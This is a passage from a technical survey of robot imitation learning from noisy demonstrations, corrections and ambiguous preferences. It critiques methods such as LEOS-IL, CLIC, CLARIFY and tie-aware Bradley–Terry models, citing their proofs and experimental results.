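Zhang and colleagues prove that the ranking error never rises if the learning rate is small enough and if, at every step, the update that improves imitation also reduces the ranking error. The second condition assumes most of what a designer would want the proof to establish. They also prove that the gradient with respect to the weights shrinks towards zero, but this leads to the best weights only if the error is a convex function of them. Even a ranking error of zero may be weak evidence that the weights are right. In their experiment on Reacher, a simulated arm, the ranking covered about ten of the 200 trajectories, and many different weightings could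 put ten trajectories in the right order.

CAIL had the highest average return in all four main experiments. Its lead was statistically significant on Reacher and on a task where a real robot arm had to carry a bottle around an obstacle, but not on Ant or on a simulated version of the bottle task. When the researchers removed every optimal demonstration from the Ant data, CAIL still led, and its lead was significant.

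### Assuming how people fail

*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) requires a record of who gave each demonstration, but no judgements of quality. It assumes that every demonstrator intends the expert's action but executes it with random error. The executed actions follow a bell curve around the intended one, and the curve is wider for less skilled people. VILD estimates the width of each person's curve together with a reward function, and gives people with narrower curves more influence on the reward.

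In a test on HalfCheetah with ten simulated demonstrators whose errors were normally distributed, as VILD assumes, VILD averaged 4,559, while the best rival method scored 1,244. VILD also ranked the demonstrators correctly by skill.

VILD treats steadiness as skill, so a teenager who steadily puts every glass in the same wrong place looks like an expert. This seems to be a problem in practice. In the experiments in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, VILD did badly even when only about a tenth of the data was poor. Those poor demonstrations came from half-trained programs, which make consistent mistakes rather than random ones. VILD did well again when the poor data came from adding Gaussian noise to expert actions.

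ILEED, a method from 2022, assumes that a person's skill can vary with the situation, so someone can be good with pans and careless with glasses. But according to Pan and colleagues, it models poor behaviour as nearly random action, so it also handles consistent bad habits poorly.

*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* makes no assumption about the form of the mistakes and doesn't need names on the folders. It assumes instead that more than half of the data is good. Its algorithm, RIL-Co, trains a classifier to tell the pool from a comparison set. Half of that set is data that looks non-expert so far, and the other half is the robot's own behaviour. The classifier's loss function is symmetric, which means that the penalties for calling an item good and for calling it bad always add up to the same constant. With such a loss, contamination only rescales and shifts the average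 penalty:

penalty on the mixed data = (α − κ/2) × penalty on clean data + a constant

Here κ is the share of the robot's behaviour that matches the expert's, so α − κ/2 is the expert share of the pool minus that of the comparison set. The best classifier for the mixed data is also the best for clean data if this difference is positive, but the worst if it is negative. Once the robot has become an expert, κ is 1 and half of the comparison set is expert behaviour, so more than half of the pool must be too. RIL-Co performed well in tests where up to 43% of the data was poor, but the proof does not cover a household where most people are bad at clearing tables.

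### From "who did this?" to "how good was this?"

Pan and colleagues designed LEOS-IL for pools in which good data may be rare. It gets its information from the names on the folders. Each demonstrator *i* has a skill αᵢ, which is the expert share of that person's folder:

pᵢ = αᵢ p_E + (1 − αᵢ) p_N

The distributions p_E and p_N are the same for everyone. So the parent and the teenager make the same good moves and the same mistakes, in different proportions. (This excludes the person who is good with pans and careless with glasses, if someone else in the household is the reverse.)

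Suppose for the moment that the robot knows the skills, 0.9 for the parent and 0.1 for the teenager, and that their folders are the same size. It trains a classifier to guess whose folder a move came from. For a move that only the expert policy makes, the right guess is "parent" with probability 0.9, and for a move that only the non-expert policy makes, it is "parent" with probability 0.1. Other moves fall in between:

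P(parent) = 0.1 + 0.8 f

The score *f* is the probability that a move is an expert move, calculated as if half of all moves were expert moves. If the classifier gives a 70% probability that a move is the parent's, the score is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8, or 0.75. The method doesn't require anyone to label individual moves as good or bad.

LEOS-IL builds this conversion into the network. The network outputs *f*, a fixed formula turns *f* into one probability per demonstrator, and training adjusts the network until those probabilities match the folders. Pan and colleagues use an earlier theorem, which guarantees that the scores are exact if the skill values are correct and the classifier is optimal.

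The robot doesn't know the skills, of course, so the algorithm estimates them too:

1. It gives each demonstrator a random skill between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. It trains the scoring network as if those skills were correct.
3. It resets each person's skill to the share of their moves that now score above 0.5.
4. It repeats the second and third steps.

To make the problem solvable, Pan and colleagues assume that the data contain some moves that only the expert policy makes and some that only the non-expert policy makes. The vaguely pairwise setting required only the second kind.

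### Collapse and inversion

Sometimes the skill estimates all drift to nearly the same value. If every αᵢ is equal, the formula predicts the same probabilities whatever the score is, so the network can't learn from the folders to score one move above another. LEOS-IL therefore checks the variance of the estimates and starts again with new random skills if it is below 0.0005. In Pan and colleagues' tests, one attempt was always enough when skills were far apart, but when they were close together, the average ranged from about three to about ten attempts, depending on the task.

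The threshold depends on outside knowledge of how much the demonstrators' skills vary, though it looks like a technical detail. Six people with skills spread evenly between 0.08 and 0.12 have a variance of only 0.00019, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm would reject the correct answer.

The other failure is inversion. If every skill αᵢ becomes 1 − αᵢ and every score *f* becomes 1 − *f*, the predicted folders stay the same, so they can't be used to tell which version is right. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check the labels of five state-action pairs, and flip all the scores and skills if most of the five are wrong. On Ant, the robot's average return was 5,434 with one question and 6,085 with five when skills were far apart, and 5,810 and 5,932 when they were close. Pan and colleagues consider one question sufficient.

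Asking the expert five questions seems safer than asking one. On Walker2d with similar skills, only 86% of the labels were right at this stage. If the questions are about randomly chosen pairs, relying on one answer leads to the wrong decision 14% of the time, compared with about 2% for the majority of five. The expert also has to be able to judge a single moment of behaviour, which is easy when a glass is being moved to a dishwasher but very hard when the behaviour is a set of joint forces in a simulated ant.

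### Turning scores into a policy

In the second stage, the robot practises by reinforcement learning, with −log(1 − f) as its reward. The scoring network keeps learning to predict the folders, and also learns to give low scores to the robot's own moves, as the discriminator in GAIL does. After each round, the algorithm takes the top-scoring fraction *k* of the demonstrations as its best guess at the expert data, and trains the network on mixtures of this data and the robot's moves. The algorithm stops revising this set once few moves enter or leave it, because a skilled robot's moves look like the expert's and would start to confuse the network.

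Even exact scores don't guarantee a good policy. A robot that maximises its total score might do best by repeating a few high-scoring moves all evening. Pan and colleagues prove that the robot recovers the expert's policy under a condition that rules this out. Write ρ_E for the expert's occupancy measure, ρ for that of any policy the robot could adopt, and R for the reward. For every such policy, the condition requires

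Σ ρ(s, a)² R(s, a) / ρ_E(s, a) ≤ Σ ρ_E(s, a) R(s, a)

with both sums over the state-action pairs that the expert visits.

Suppose the expert spends half the evening rinsing plates and half stacking them, and each activity earns a reward of 1. With occupancies scaled to sum to 1, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. For a robot that only rinses, the left-hand side is 1²/0.5 = 2, so the condition fails. It will fail in most tasks where the robot can spend extra time on one part of good behaviour.

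The condition also comes close to assuming the conclusion. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality used in the proof also shows that any policy with a higher total reward than the expert's must break the condition. Checking the condition would require already knowing the expert's occupancy measure. The theorem also assumes that every score is below 1, so that rewards are finite. But a move that only the expert policy makes should score exactly 1, and the skill estimates depend on such moves existing, so strictly speaking the two assumptions can't both hold. The evidence for LEOS-IL is therefore mostly experimental.

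### Six simulated demonstrators

Pan and colleagues built six demonstrators for each task, with 5,000 state-action pairs each. Each demonstrator mixed data from a fully trained program and an early version of the same program. In the wide-skill test, the demonstrators' skill levels were evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9. In the low-skill test, they ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, so only a tenth of the data came from the fully trained program.

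The table gives average returns. WGAIL is a version of GAIL that weights each sample using the discriminator's output. "Good data only" means GAIL trained on only the data from the fully trained program, which no real learner could pick out.

| Test | Task | GAIL, good data only | GAIL | ILEED | RIL-Co | WGAIL | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide skill | Ant | 5,660 | 1,387 | 1,428 | 102 | 1,744 | 6,085 |
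| | HalfCheetah | 9,278 | 3,036 | 1,526 | 1,632 | 4,336 | 8,751 |
| | Swimmer | 294 | 77 | 17 | 29 | 116 | 305 |
| | Walker2d | 3,703 | 949 | 440 | 1,187 | 665 | 3,959 |
| Low skill | Ant | 5,542 | 1,440 | 1,377 | 2 | 972 | 5,932 |
| | HalfCheetah | 9,194 | 3,163 | 3,768 | 964 | 3,976 | 7,335 |
| | Swimmer | 244 | 37 | 34 | 45 | 49 | 195 |
| | Walker2d | 3,533 | 738 | 605 | 1,140 | 704 | 2,962 |

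In the wide-skill test, LEOS-IL achieved at least twice the return of the best competing method and roughly matched GAIL trained only on good data. In the low-skill test, it still beat every method trained on the mixed data, reaching 80% to 84% of the return of GAIL trained on good data on three tasks and exceeding it on Ant.

Some of the competing methods seem to perform worse than they should, though. On HalfCheetah, the fully trained program averaged 15,948 and the early version 4,030, yet GAIL, trained on an equal mixture of the two, scored less than either. Perhaps a body that keeps switching between two gaits moves worse than it would with either one. The Swimmer result also depends on when training stops. The table averages each method's last five saved policies, but ILEED's best saved policy scored 345 in the wide-skill test and 255 in the low-skill test, above LEOS-IL's averages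 in both. Picking that policy requires the true reward, which ILEED doesn't have. On the other three tasks, even ILEED's best policy was far behind LEOS-IL.

#### How well it sorts the data

When skills were widely spread, the first stage estimated them with an average error below 0.004 and labelled almost every move correctly. In the low-skill test, it overestimated the skills on Walker2d, putting them between 0.18 and 0.29 when they were really between 0.05 and 0.15. Precision, the share of moves labelled good that really were good, fell to 79% on Swimmer, 74% on HalfCheetah, 52% on Ant and 43% on Walker2d.

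A likely reason is the assumption behind *f* that half of all moves are expert moves. A move that is equally typical of both policies scores 0.5. If only a tenth of the moves in the pool are expert moves, such a move has a 10% chance of being one, so a cut-off of 0.5 lets in many bad moves. The assumption is also exactly right for the wide-skill test. In the low-skill test on Ant, changing the assumed share to 0.6 cut the first stage's accuracy from 90% to 20%, and changing it to 0.4 made the network label every move as bad.

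By the end of the second stage, precision had risen to between 88% and almost 100%. But Pan and colleagues had set *k*, the fraction of the data that counts as expert, to the true average skill, which was 0.5 in one test and 0.1 in the other. In the low-skill test, the algorithm therefore kept 3,000 moves, exactly the number of good ones. At least part of the gain must come from setting *k* to the correct value.

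This setting matters a great deal. In the low-skill test on Ant, returns changed with *k* as follows:

| Fraction *k* treated as expert | Average return |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5,888 |
| 0.10 (the true share) | 5,932 |
| 0.15 | 3,663 |
| 0.20 | 1,757 |

A designer who doesn't know the true share of good data might use the average of the algorithm's own skill estimates. On Ant that average was 0.197, almost twice the true share and close to the worst value in the table. Guessing low is much safer, since using half the true share barely reduced performance. Still, one expert answer is not enough for LEOS-IL. It also needs an estimate of the good share that isn't too high, and its own first stage can't reliably supply one when good data is scarce.

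The demonstrators also fit the theory perfectly, because all six drew on the same two programs. Real people have their own styles. If a left-handed aunt clears the table as well as the parent does but with different movements, a classifier can recognise her folder by those movements, and the model can't distinguish that difference from a difference in skill. Pan and colleagues didn't test demonstrators with different styles.

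### Paying for written critiques

A designer who can gather more information might collect comments on each action. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, start with a small set of expert recordings and a larger set of mixed quality, and attach a short written critique to every state-action pair. Each critique covers progress on the task, whether the action is good, and how to correct the movement.

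A small language model learns from all the data to predict the critique given the state and action. The policy then learns to copy the expert's actions, with an extra penalty whenever its own action makes the expert's critique less likely than the expert's action does. The policy thus benefits indirectly from the poor recordings, which teach the language model what bad actions look like. Yang and colleagues prove that a small penalty implies performance close to the expert's on the states the expert visits. The proof assumes, among other things, that different actions in the same state lead to distinguishable critiques.

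Adding critiques to behaviour cloning raised the success rate from 54.8% to 80.4% on a task where a robot arm puts a lid on a box, and from 34.4% to 47.2% on one where it pushes two blocks to their targets. Diffusion policies gained less, rising from 64.8% to 69.2% and from 83.6% to 88.0%. The critiques also helped when the researchers replaced the separate expert set with runs of actions that had favourable critiques. On the lid task, only a third of the data in the least selective version came from experts, and behaviour cloning succeeded 71.3% of the time with critiques and 50.0% without.

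The wording may matter less than the content. Yang and colleagues also trained policies on categories containing the same three kinds of information. With behaviour cloning, these policies did slightly better than those trained on sentences on the lid task (82.0%) and a parking task, but worse on the other six tasks.

People didn't write these critiques either; a program chose stock phrases using hand-written rules based on factors such as the distance to an object and whether the gripper was closed. When o4-mini, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, wrote them instead, behaviour cloning succeeded on the lid task 55.2% of the time, about the same as with no critiques. o4-mini's advice on movement agreed with the rules only 18.8% of the time. A larger language model for predicting the critiques raised the diffusion policy's success rate to 71.2%, slightly above its rate with the rule-based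 critiques, but behaviour cloning reached only 61.6%.

Most of the benefit therefore came from rules written by someone who already knew what a good action looks like in each task. A family that recorded its table clearing because good clearing is hard to write down would struggle to produce such rules.

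## Corrections that point in the right direction but are not exact

A parent who can't write rules for clearing a table can still take the joystick when the robot's gripper heads for the wrong side of a glass. The parent's steering will usually be better than the robot's, but not exactly right.

Overshooting becomes easier as the robot improves. If the gripper is 1 cm from where it should be, a push of more than 2 cm leaves it farther away, even in exactly the right direction. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, therefore ask people only for a direction. Any direction within 90° of the steepest improvement is valid, so half of all directions qualify however close the robot is to its goal. Their robot plans with a weighted sum of features, and each correction rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. In a user study, people succeeded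 more often and with fewer corrections than when the size of the push mattered. However, designers have to list the relevant features in advance.

Behaviour cloning needs no such list, but it treats the joystick reading as exactly the action the person meant. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) trace this problem to the loss function. The loss is derived using the actions the person meant to show, but in practice designers use the actions the person actually showed, including the errors.

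### Turning a correction into a set

*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) presents CLIC, a method that treats each correction as a set of acceptable actions. CLIC stores the robot's action aʳ and the person's action aʰ, and builds a set that includes aʰ and excludes aʳ. It assumes that the set contains at least one of the best actions, which need not be aʰ.

If the person took over the controls (an absolute correction), the set can be a ball around the person's action, containing every action *a* with

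‖a − aʰ‖ ≤ (1 − ε) × ‖aʳ − aʰ‖

With ε = 0.5, the radius is half the length of the correction. As ε approaches 1, the ball shrinks to the single point aʰ and CLIC turns into behaviour cloning.

A tap on a "right" button is a relative correction, which gives a direction but no distance. Suppose the gripper is standing still and should move 4 cm/s to the right and 1 cm/s forward, written (4, 1). CLIC turns the tap into a small fixed step, say (1, 0). The best action lies far outside a ball of radius 0.5 around that step.

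For relative corrections, CLIC therefore uses a cone that starts near the robot's action and opens in the direction of the tap. CLIC generates other steps of the same length at a fixed angle to the tap, and keeps only the actions that are closer to the person's step than to any generated one. If the angle is 60°, the cone extends 30° to either side of the tap. The best action is about 14° off the tap's direction, so this cone contains it.

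A partial correction covers only some of the controls. If the parent steers one arm of a two-armed robot, the recorded action combines the parent's movement of that arm with whatever the robot was doing with the other, and behaviour cloning copies both. The 100° cone that Li and colleagues used for partial corrections leaves the other arm only roughly unconstrained, although they describe it as unconstrained. The set defined by this cone contains the right action for both arms only if the uncorrected arm's error is at most about 7% larger than the corrected arm's.

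### Where three corrections overlap

One set usually contains many bad actions, so CLIC relies on several corrections to narrow the answer. Suppose the parent takes over three times in the same situation, and the best action is still (4, 1). With ε = 0.5, the balls are:

| Robot's action | Parent's action | Parent's error | Acceptable actions | Area of overlap so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (6, 0) | 2.2 | Within 3 of (6, 0) | 28.3 |
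| (8, 0) | (2, 0) | 2.2 | Within 3 of (2, 0) | 6.2 |
| (4, −2) | (4, 2) | 1.0 | Within 2 of (4, 2) | 2.9 |

The final overlap runs from about 3 to 5 cm/s rightward and from 0 to 2.2 cm/s forward. It contains the best action, which the parent never showed, and its area is about a tenth of the first ball's.

Li and colleagues prove that, in a single state, the overlap eventually contains only best actions under three conditions. The policy must keep some probability on the actions still in the overlap, the person must have some chance of correcting any action that isn't best, and every set must contain a best action. The proof covers only states whose best actions form one connected region. If the robot can pass a jug on either side, for example, corrections towards the left and the right may produce sets that don't overlap.

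A robot with continuous sensor readings is almost never in exactly the same state twice, so in practice CLIC relies on the policy network to generalize from each correction to similar states.

### Training on sets

CLIC trains the policy on one set after another, so that probability concentrates where the sets overlap, without calculating the overlaps themselves. The policy is an energy-based model, a network that assigns each action a in state s an energy E(s, a) and gives it a probability proportional to exp(−E(s, a)).

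For each correction, CLIC samples 512 actions from the current policy and adds aʳ and aʰ. It multiplies each action's probability by a membership score, which is close to 1 well inside the set and falls smoothly towards 0 outside it. It then rescales these products to get target probabilities, and a training step moves the policy towards them.

Suppose the policy gives 70% to (0, 0), 10% to (4, 1) and 20% to (8, 0). The first ball excludes (0, 0), so with a sharp boundary (4, 1) rises to 33% and (8, 0) to 67%. The robot is now likely to try (8, 0), the mistake that the parent's second correction rules out. When Li and colleagues gave all actions in a set equal weight, regardless of their current probabilities, performance was much worse.

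Implicit behaviour cloning uses the same kind of network, but raises the probability of aʰ and lowers that of every other sampled action, including good ones nearby. Given the three corrections above, it would tend to form a separate peak at each of the parent's errors. It formed separate peaks in a two-dimensional test with six or seven noisy corrections, while CLIC's peak settled near the best action.

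A policy that averaged the parent's actions would choose (4, 0.67), which is also close to the best action. But averaging fails when there are two different good actions. For example, averaging a path to the left of a jug with a path to the right gives a path that hits the jug.

### Tests with a simulated teacher

Li and colleagues tested CLIC on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, placing a nut on a peg, moving a can and lifting an object with two arms. A program acted as the teacher and gave corrections when the robot's action differed too much from the program's. The table gives success rates averaged over the four tasks, recalculated from the task results because some of the paper's printed averages don't match them. HG-DAgger uses behaviour cloning on takeovers to train a policy that outputs one action per state.

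| Method | Accurate takeovers | Random noise | Direction wrong by 45° | Relative corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIC with cones | 95% | 91% | 88% | 93% |
| CLIC with balls | 97% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Diffusion policy | 96% | 34% | 30% | 2% |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 58% | 20% | 32% | 18% |
| HG-DAgger | 78% | 17% | 28% | Not tested |

Treating accurate corrections as sets of actions barely reduced performance, and with noisy corrections CLIC's performance fell far less than that of the other methods. HG-DAgger's collapse is surprising because Li and colleagues expect single-action policies to average out errors in takeovers. Perhaps the robot received too few corrections in similar states for the errors to cancel.

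With partial corrections on the two-arm task, CLIC succeeded 99% of the time with cones and 92% with balls, compared with 90% for the diffusion policy. Ambient diffusion, a method for corrupted data, also succeeded 99% of the time. It requires a known pattern of corruption, which partial corrections provide because only the uncorrected arm's part of the action is unreliable.

The researchers also gave CLIC an advantage by matching its cone width to errors they had created themselves. They used 30° cones for accurate and relative corrections and 100° cones for noisy and partial ones. This may not matter much, because on the nut task, widths between about 90° and 120° worked well both with accurate corrections and with directions wrong by 45°.

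CLIC lost its lead over diffusion policies in a later comparison by some of the same researchers. In *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the robots camera images and let the diffusion policies plan 16 actions at a time, while CLIC still chose one at a time. CLIC averaged 77% with accurate takeovers and 61% with noisy ones, compared with 88% and 71% for the ordinary diffusion policy.

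The new method, SDP, trains a diffusion policy on sets. It draws a ball for each of the 16 actions and generates a plan with the current policy. If an action in the plan falls outside its ball, SDP replaces it with the person's action. SDP reached 92% and 87%, a gain over the ordinary diffusion policy of 4 points with accurate corrections and about 15 with noisy ones. The two methods differ only in their training targets, so this comparison is better evidence for using sets than the CLIC experiments are.

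### Real robots and real people

People gave the corrections in the real-robot experiments. In one task, a robot arm had to push a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one. From the ten hardest starting positions, CLIC succeeded 80% of the time, a diffusion policy 30% and implicit behaviour cloning 10%. SDP later succeeded in 35 of 40 hard trials on the same task, compared with 23 for an ordinary diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations and corrections.

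CLIC also learned to catch a swinging ball from relative and partial corrections. After 74 minutes of training, it caught the ball on the first attempt 40% of the time and always within two attempts. Demonstrating a catch with the available controls was too hard, so corrections were the practical way to teach the task. The researchers didn't test a competing method on this task.

On a table-assembly task, both SDP and the ordinary diffusion policy did better with 30 demonstrations plus corrections than with 60 demonstrations, though the two datasets were about the same size. People had mostly corrected the difficult insertions, whereas 41% of the steps in the demonstrations were spent tightening parts.

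Sagheb and Losey tested sets of actions as a way to handle errors in demonstrations from 20 people, who steered a robot arm in air hockey and controlled three simulated systems. Their method, Counter-BC, learns from ordinary demonstrations, which provide no robot action for setting the size of each set, so it places a ball of the same radius around every demonstrated action. It then trains the policy to select actions confidently within the balls. Because networks tend to give similar outputs in similar states, this favours a simple policy whose actions stay within the balls over one that reproduces every wobble of the joystick. Counter-BC did better than behaviour cloning in air hockey and on the simulated tasks.

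### Sets that miss the best action and sets that are too wide

CLIC with balls scored 0% on relative corrections because a ball around a small step excludes the best action. A cone can also exclude it, and when the teacher's direction was wrong by 45°, success on the nut task fell once the cone was narrower than 90°.

An occasional set that excludes the best action does less harm than the convergence proof might suggest. Because CLIC uses smooth set boundaries and trains gradually, later corrections can restore that action, whereas strictly intersecting the sets would eliminate it permanently. Even the widest possible ball contains the best action only if the person's action is closer to the best action than to the robot's action. Under the random noise in the CLIC tests, about 24% of corrections fail this condition, yet CLIC with balls still succeeded 94% of the time.

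Those tests leave out one likely kind of human error. The simulated noise scaled with the size of the necessary correction, as does the radius of CLIC's balls. A shaky hand may instead be off by 1 cm/s whatever the size of the correction. With ε = 0.5, a correction of 6 cm/s gives a ball of radius 3 cm/s, which covers that error, but a correction of 1 cm/s gives a radius of only 0.5 cm/s. The balls could then start to miss the right action as the robot improves and needs smaller corrections. Counter-BC's fixed radius avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose the radius.

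Making every set very wide can worsen performance. With accurate corrections, CLIC's success on the nut task fell once the cone was wider than 120°. A method that learns only that the person's action is better than the robot's never succeeded on three of the four simulated tasks, even with accurate corrections. In Counter-BC, a radius much larger than people's errors can give worse results than behaviour cloning. If the balls cover every possible action, a robot that always takes the same action satisfies them all.

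Schmittle and colleagues assume that following a correction closes at least a certain fraction of the gap in loss between the robot's action and the best one. Their bound on the robot's total excess loss over *T* rounds is proportional to √T divided by that fraction, so corrections that are half as informative double the bound.

A set is harder to justify when no person has corrected the action. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) lets later versions of a policy propose new actions for situations the robot handled earlier on its own. Its method, SeRA, keeps a proposal if it stays nearly the same across at least ten versions, and draws a ball around it that reaches as far as the old action. With SeRA, a real robot successfully picked two tomatoes in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 40% for SDP with the same human corrections. Half of this gain came from using incomplete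 stretches of correction that SDP discards.

In simulation, copying the proposals exactly did much worse than using balls. On a three-piece assembly task with previously collected data, copying succeeded 38% of the time and using balls succeeded 99% of the time. But agreement between versions doesn't guarantee that a ball contains a good action, because the versions all learned from the same person's corrections and can share a mistake.

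No choice of width helps if the person is wrong about the goal. CLIC's convergence proof assumes the teacher may correct any action that isn't the best one. A parent who wrongly believes that glasses are safe at the edge of the rack will correct the robot until it puts them there, then stop correcting it.

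## Preferences that annotators cannot state clearly

Choosing the better of two clips takes less skill than steering a robot, but people sometimes can't choose. A parent watching two clips of table clearing may find them equally good because they differ only in the order the robot stacked the plates. One clip may be slightly better in a way the parent can't see, such as a glass standing a few millimetres further from the edge. Or each clip may be better on a different criterion, because the robot was fast and noisy in one and slow and quiet in the other.

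Sometimes the parent answers easily, but the answer depends on something missing from the learner's data. For example, the parent prefers the fast clip in the afternoon and the quiet one when the toddler is asleep. If the data doesn't include the time, the parent's answers about the same two clips seem to contradict each other.

In the vague-comparison model of Cai and colleagues, annotators who can't tell which demonstration is better have to guess. If they had a "can't tell" button, the designers would have to decide what to do with the undecided answers.

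### What an undecided answer does to the reward

Suppose 100 people compare clips A and B. Forty choose A, ten choose B and fifty can't tell. With only two clips, the Bradley–Terry score difference is the logarithm of A's votes divided by B's, so it depends heavily on what happens to the other fifty:

| Treatment of the 50 undecided answers | Votes for A and B | Learned score difference |
|---|---|---|
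| Force a choice, with random guesses | 65 and 35 | 0.62 |
| Record a tie as half a vote each | 65 and 35 | 0.62 |
| Discard them | 40 and 10 | 1.39 |
| Fit Davidson's tie model | 40, 10 and 50 ties | 1.39 |
| Fit Rao and Kupper's tie model | 40, 10 and 50 ties | 0.90 |

The last two rows use extensions of Bradley–Terry that predict ties. Davidson's model gives A, B and a tie the weights exp(Δ/2), exp(−Δ/2) and ν, where Δ is the score difference and ν sets how common ties are. Rao and Kupper's gives A a win with probability

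exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + θ exp(r(B)))

and B a win by the same formula with A and B swapped. The remaining probability goes to ties, which become more common as θ rises above 1.

The right model depends on why people were undecided. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains, Rao and Kupper had in mind judges who can't sense a small difference. Davidson wanted the ratio of A's wins to B's to depend only on their scores. Discarding ties doesn't bias the estimated difference in scores if Davidson is right, but if Rao and Kupper are right, the true difference here is 0.90, which discarding ties overestimates and forcing a choice underestimates.

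*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives a formula for this shrinkage under Rao and Kupper's model. Forced choices pull the learned difference towards zero by at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)). In the example θ is about 3.67, so the limit is 0.68. The better clip still scores higher, but the learner underestimates its advantage, which matters when the robot has to weigh that advantage against something else. Liu and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned with ties did better than those fine-tuned without them, but the tie labels came from other language models because human datasets with ties are scarce. A tie model isn't always an improvement. In *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), which ranks algorithms by their results on many datasets, Davidson's model fitted worse than simple rules such as counting a tie as half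 a win for each algorithm.

Discarding "can't tell" answers also loses information. If none of the 100 people can tell which clip is better, recording their answers as ties trains the network to give the clips equal scores. Without those answers, the difference between the scores depends on what the network infers from other clips.

None of these treatments suits cases where criteria conflict. If two clips are equally good, making one slightly faster should settle the choice. But a parent torn between a fast, noisy clip and a slow, quiet one may still be torn when the fast one gets a second faster. A single score cannot represent both comparisons as ties, because the original fast clip and its faster version would both need the same score as the quiet clip, yet the faster version should score higher than the original.

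### Asking questions that people can answer

A learner can also try to avoid unanswerable questions. In *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the learner has a fixed collection of recordings and no rewards. It shows a teacher two clips of 50 time steps each, and the teacher picks one or skips the question. CLARIFY leaves skipped pairs out of reward learning, but uses them to learn which pairs are hard to tell apart.

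An encoder network turns each clip into a point on a map with 16 dimensions. Two losses shape the map. The first, the ambiguity loss, is

average distance between skipped pairs − average distance between answered pairs

Minimising it pulls indistinguishable clips together and pushes distinguishable ones apart. It ignores which clip won, so the second loss, the quadrilateral loss, adds that information. For two answered questions, in which W beat L and W′ beat L′, it is

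d(W, W′) + d(L, L′) − d(W, L′) − d(W′, L)

where *d* is distance on the map. This draws winners towards winners and losers towards losers. A mediocre clip that beat a terrible one will sometimes move towards an excellent clip, but better clips win more often, so the errors should partly average out. Because the loss uses pairs of questions, *n* answers provide roughly *n*² training examples. Two further terms require the map to retain enough information to predict the recorded actions and stop it from growing without limit.

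CLARIFY then uses past answers to estimate how often the teacher could answer at each distance, and samples new pairs mostly from the distances where answers were common. It averages two weightings, one based on the answered share minus the skipped share and the other on the ratio of the answered share to the skipped share. If the teacher answered 80% of questions at one distance and 60% at another, the difference favours the first distance by 0.6 to 0.2, and the ratio favours it by 4 to 1.5. Among the sampled pairs, CLARIFY asks about those on which three reward models disagree most. Always taking the distance with the clearest answers cut success from 77.5% to 61.3% on a task where a robot arm turns a dial. Mu and colleagues think this happened because the questions became too alike.

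#### Two weak guarantees

Mu and colleagues claim that the map with the lowest ambiguity loss places every answered pair farther apart than every skipped pair. They argue that if two pairs broke this rule, moving the points slightly would lower the loss. But the same movement also lowers the loss when no pair breaks the rule. Without a limit on the map's size, stretching it can keep lowering the loss forever, so no map has the lowest loss.

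They also claim that the quadrilateral loss separates all winners from all losers by a flat boundary, with a margin of half the distance between the two groups' centres. They prove this for the centres and then assert it for every point. But a clip that wins one comparison and loses another would have to lie on both sides of the boundary.

#### Simulated teachers and three human runs

The experiments are better evidence. A program acted as the teacher and skipped a question when the total rewards of the two clips differed by less than a threshold, set to half the average reward of a clip in the results below. OPRL, a competing method, queries the pairs on which its reward models disagree most. The results are success rates, except on the walking task, where they are returns.

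| Task | Answerable questions, OPRL | Answerable questions, CLARIFY | Result, OPRL | Result, CLARIFY | Result with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a dial | 31.7% | 76.3% | 57.3% | 77.5% | 76.5% |
| Hammer a nail | 12.7% | 62.7% | 14.8% | 26.8% | 72.0% |
| Sweep an object into place | 25.6% | 68.7% | 61.0% | 68.0% | 79.4% |
| Walk | 15.6% | 46.9% | 646 | 796 | 830 |

OPRL's questions were harder to answer than any other method's, probably because reward models' predictions differ most on clips that are nearly equal. Across nine tasks and two thresholds, CLARIFY had the best average result in 17 of 18 cases. It still did far worse than training with true rewards on hammering and two other difficult tasks.

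One competing method, LiRE, normally records near-equal pairs as ties, but the researchers made it discard them in this comparison. The comparison therefore doesn't show that discarding undecided answers is better than recording ties.

In the human study, people were asked 100 questions per run about the walking task, with three runs per method. They could answer 63% of CLARIFY's questions and 53% of OPRL's, and their answers matched the true ranking 87% of the time for CLARIFY and 67% for OPRL. The resulting policies averaged returns of 421 for CLARIFY and 266 for OPRL. However, the labellers were the researchers themselves, and their instructions settled most conflicts between criteria in advance by ranking stability first, then speed, then posture.

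Without such a rule, if a parent skips the choice between a fast, noisy clip and a slow, quiet one, CLARIFY's ambiguity loss pulls these two very different clips together. The learner will then tend to avoid similar questions, and may never learn how the family weighs speed against noise.

### A fourth possible answer

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat conflicting preferences as information. An annotator comparing two clips can answer that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The paper cites an experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues in which people who could defer a decision chose more consistently than people who had to decide.

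Instead of one score, each clip has a score for each objective, and a vector δ holds the differences between the two clips. The model gives the answers these weights:

- First clip better: exp(sum of δ / 2)
- Second clip better: exp(−sum of δ / 2)
- Equally good: exp(α)
- Incomparable: exp(γ × spread of δ + β)

The spread is the length of the vector that remains after subtracting the average difference from each entry. It is zero when one clip is ahead by the same amount on every objective. With two objectives, speed and quiet, and with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model predicts:

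| First clip's advantage in speed and quiet | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
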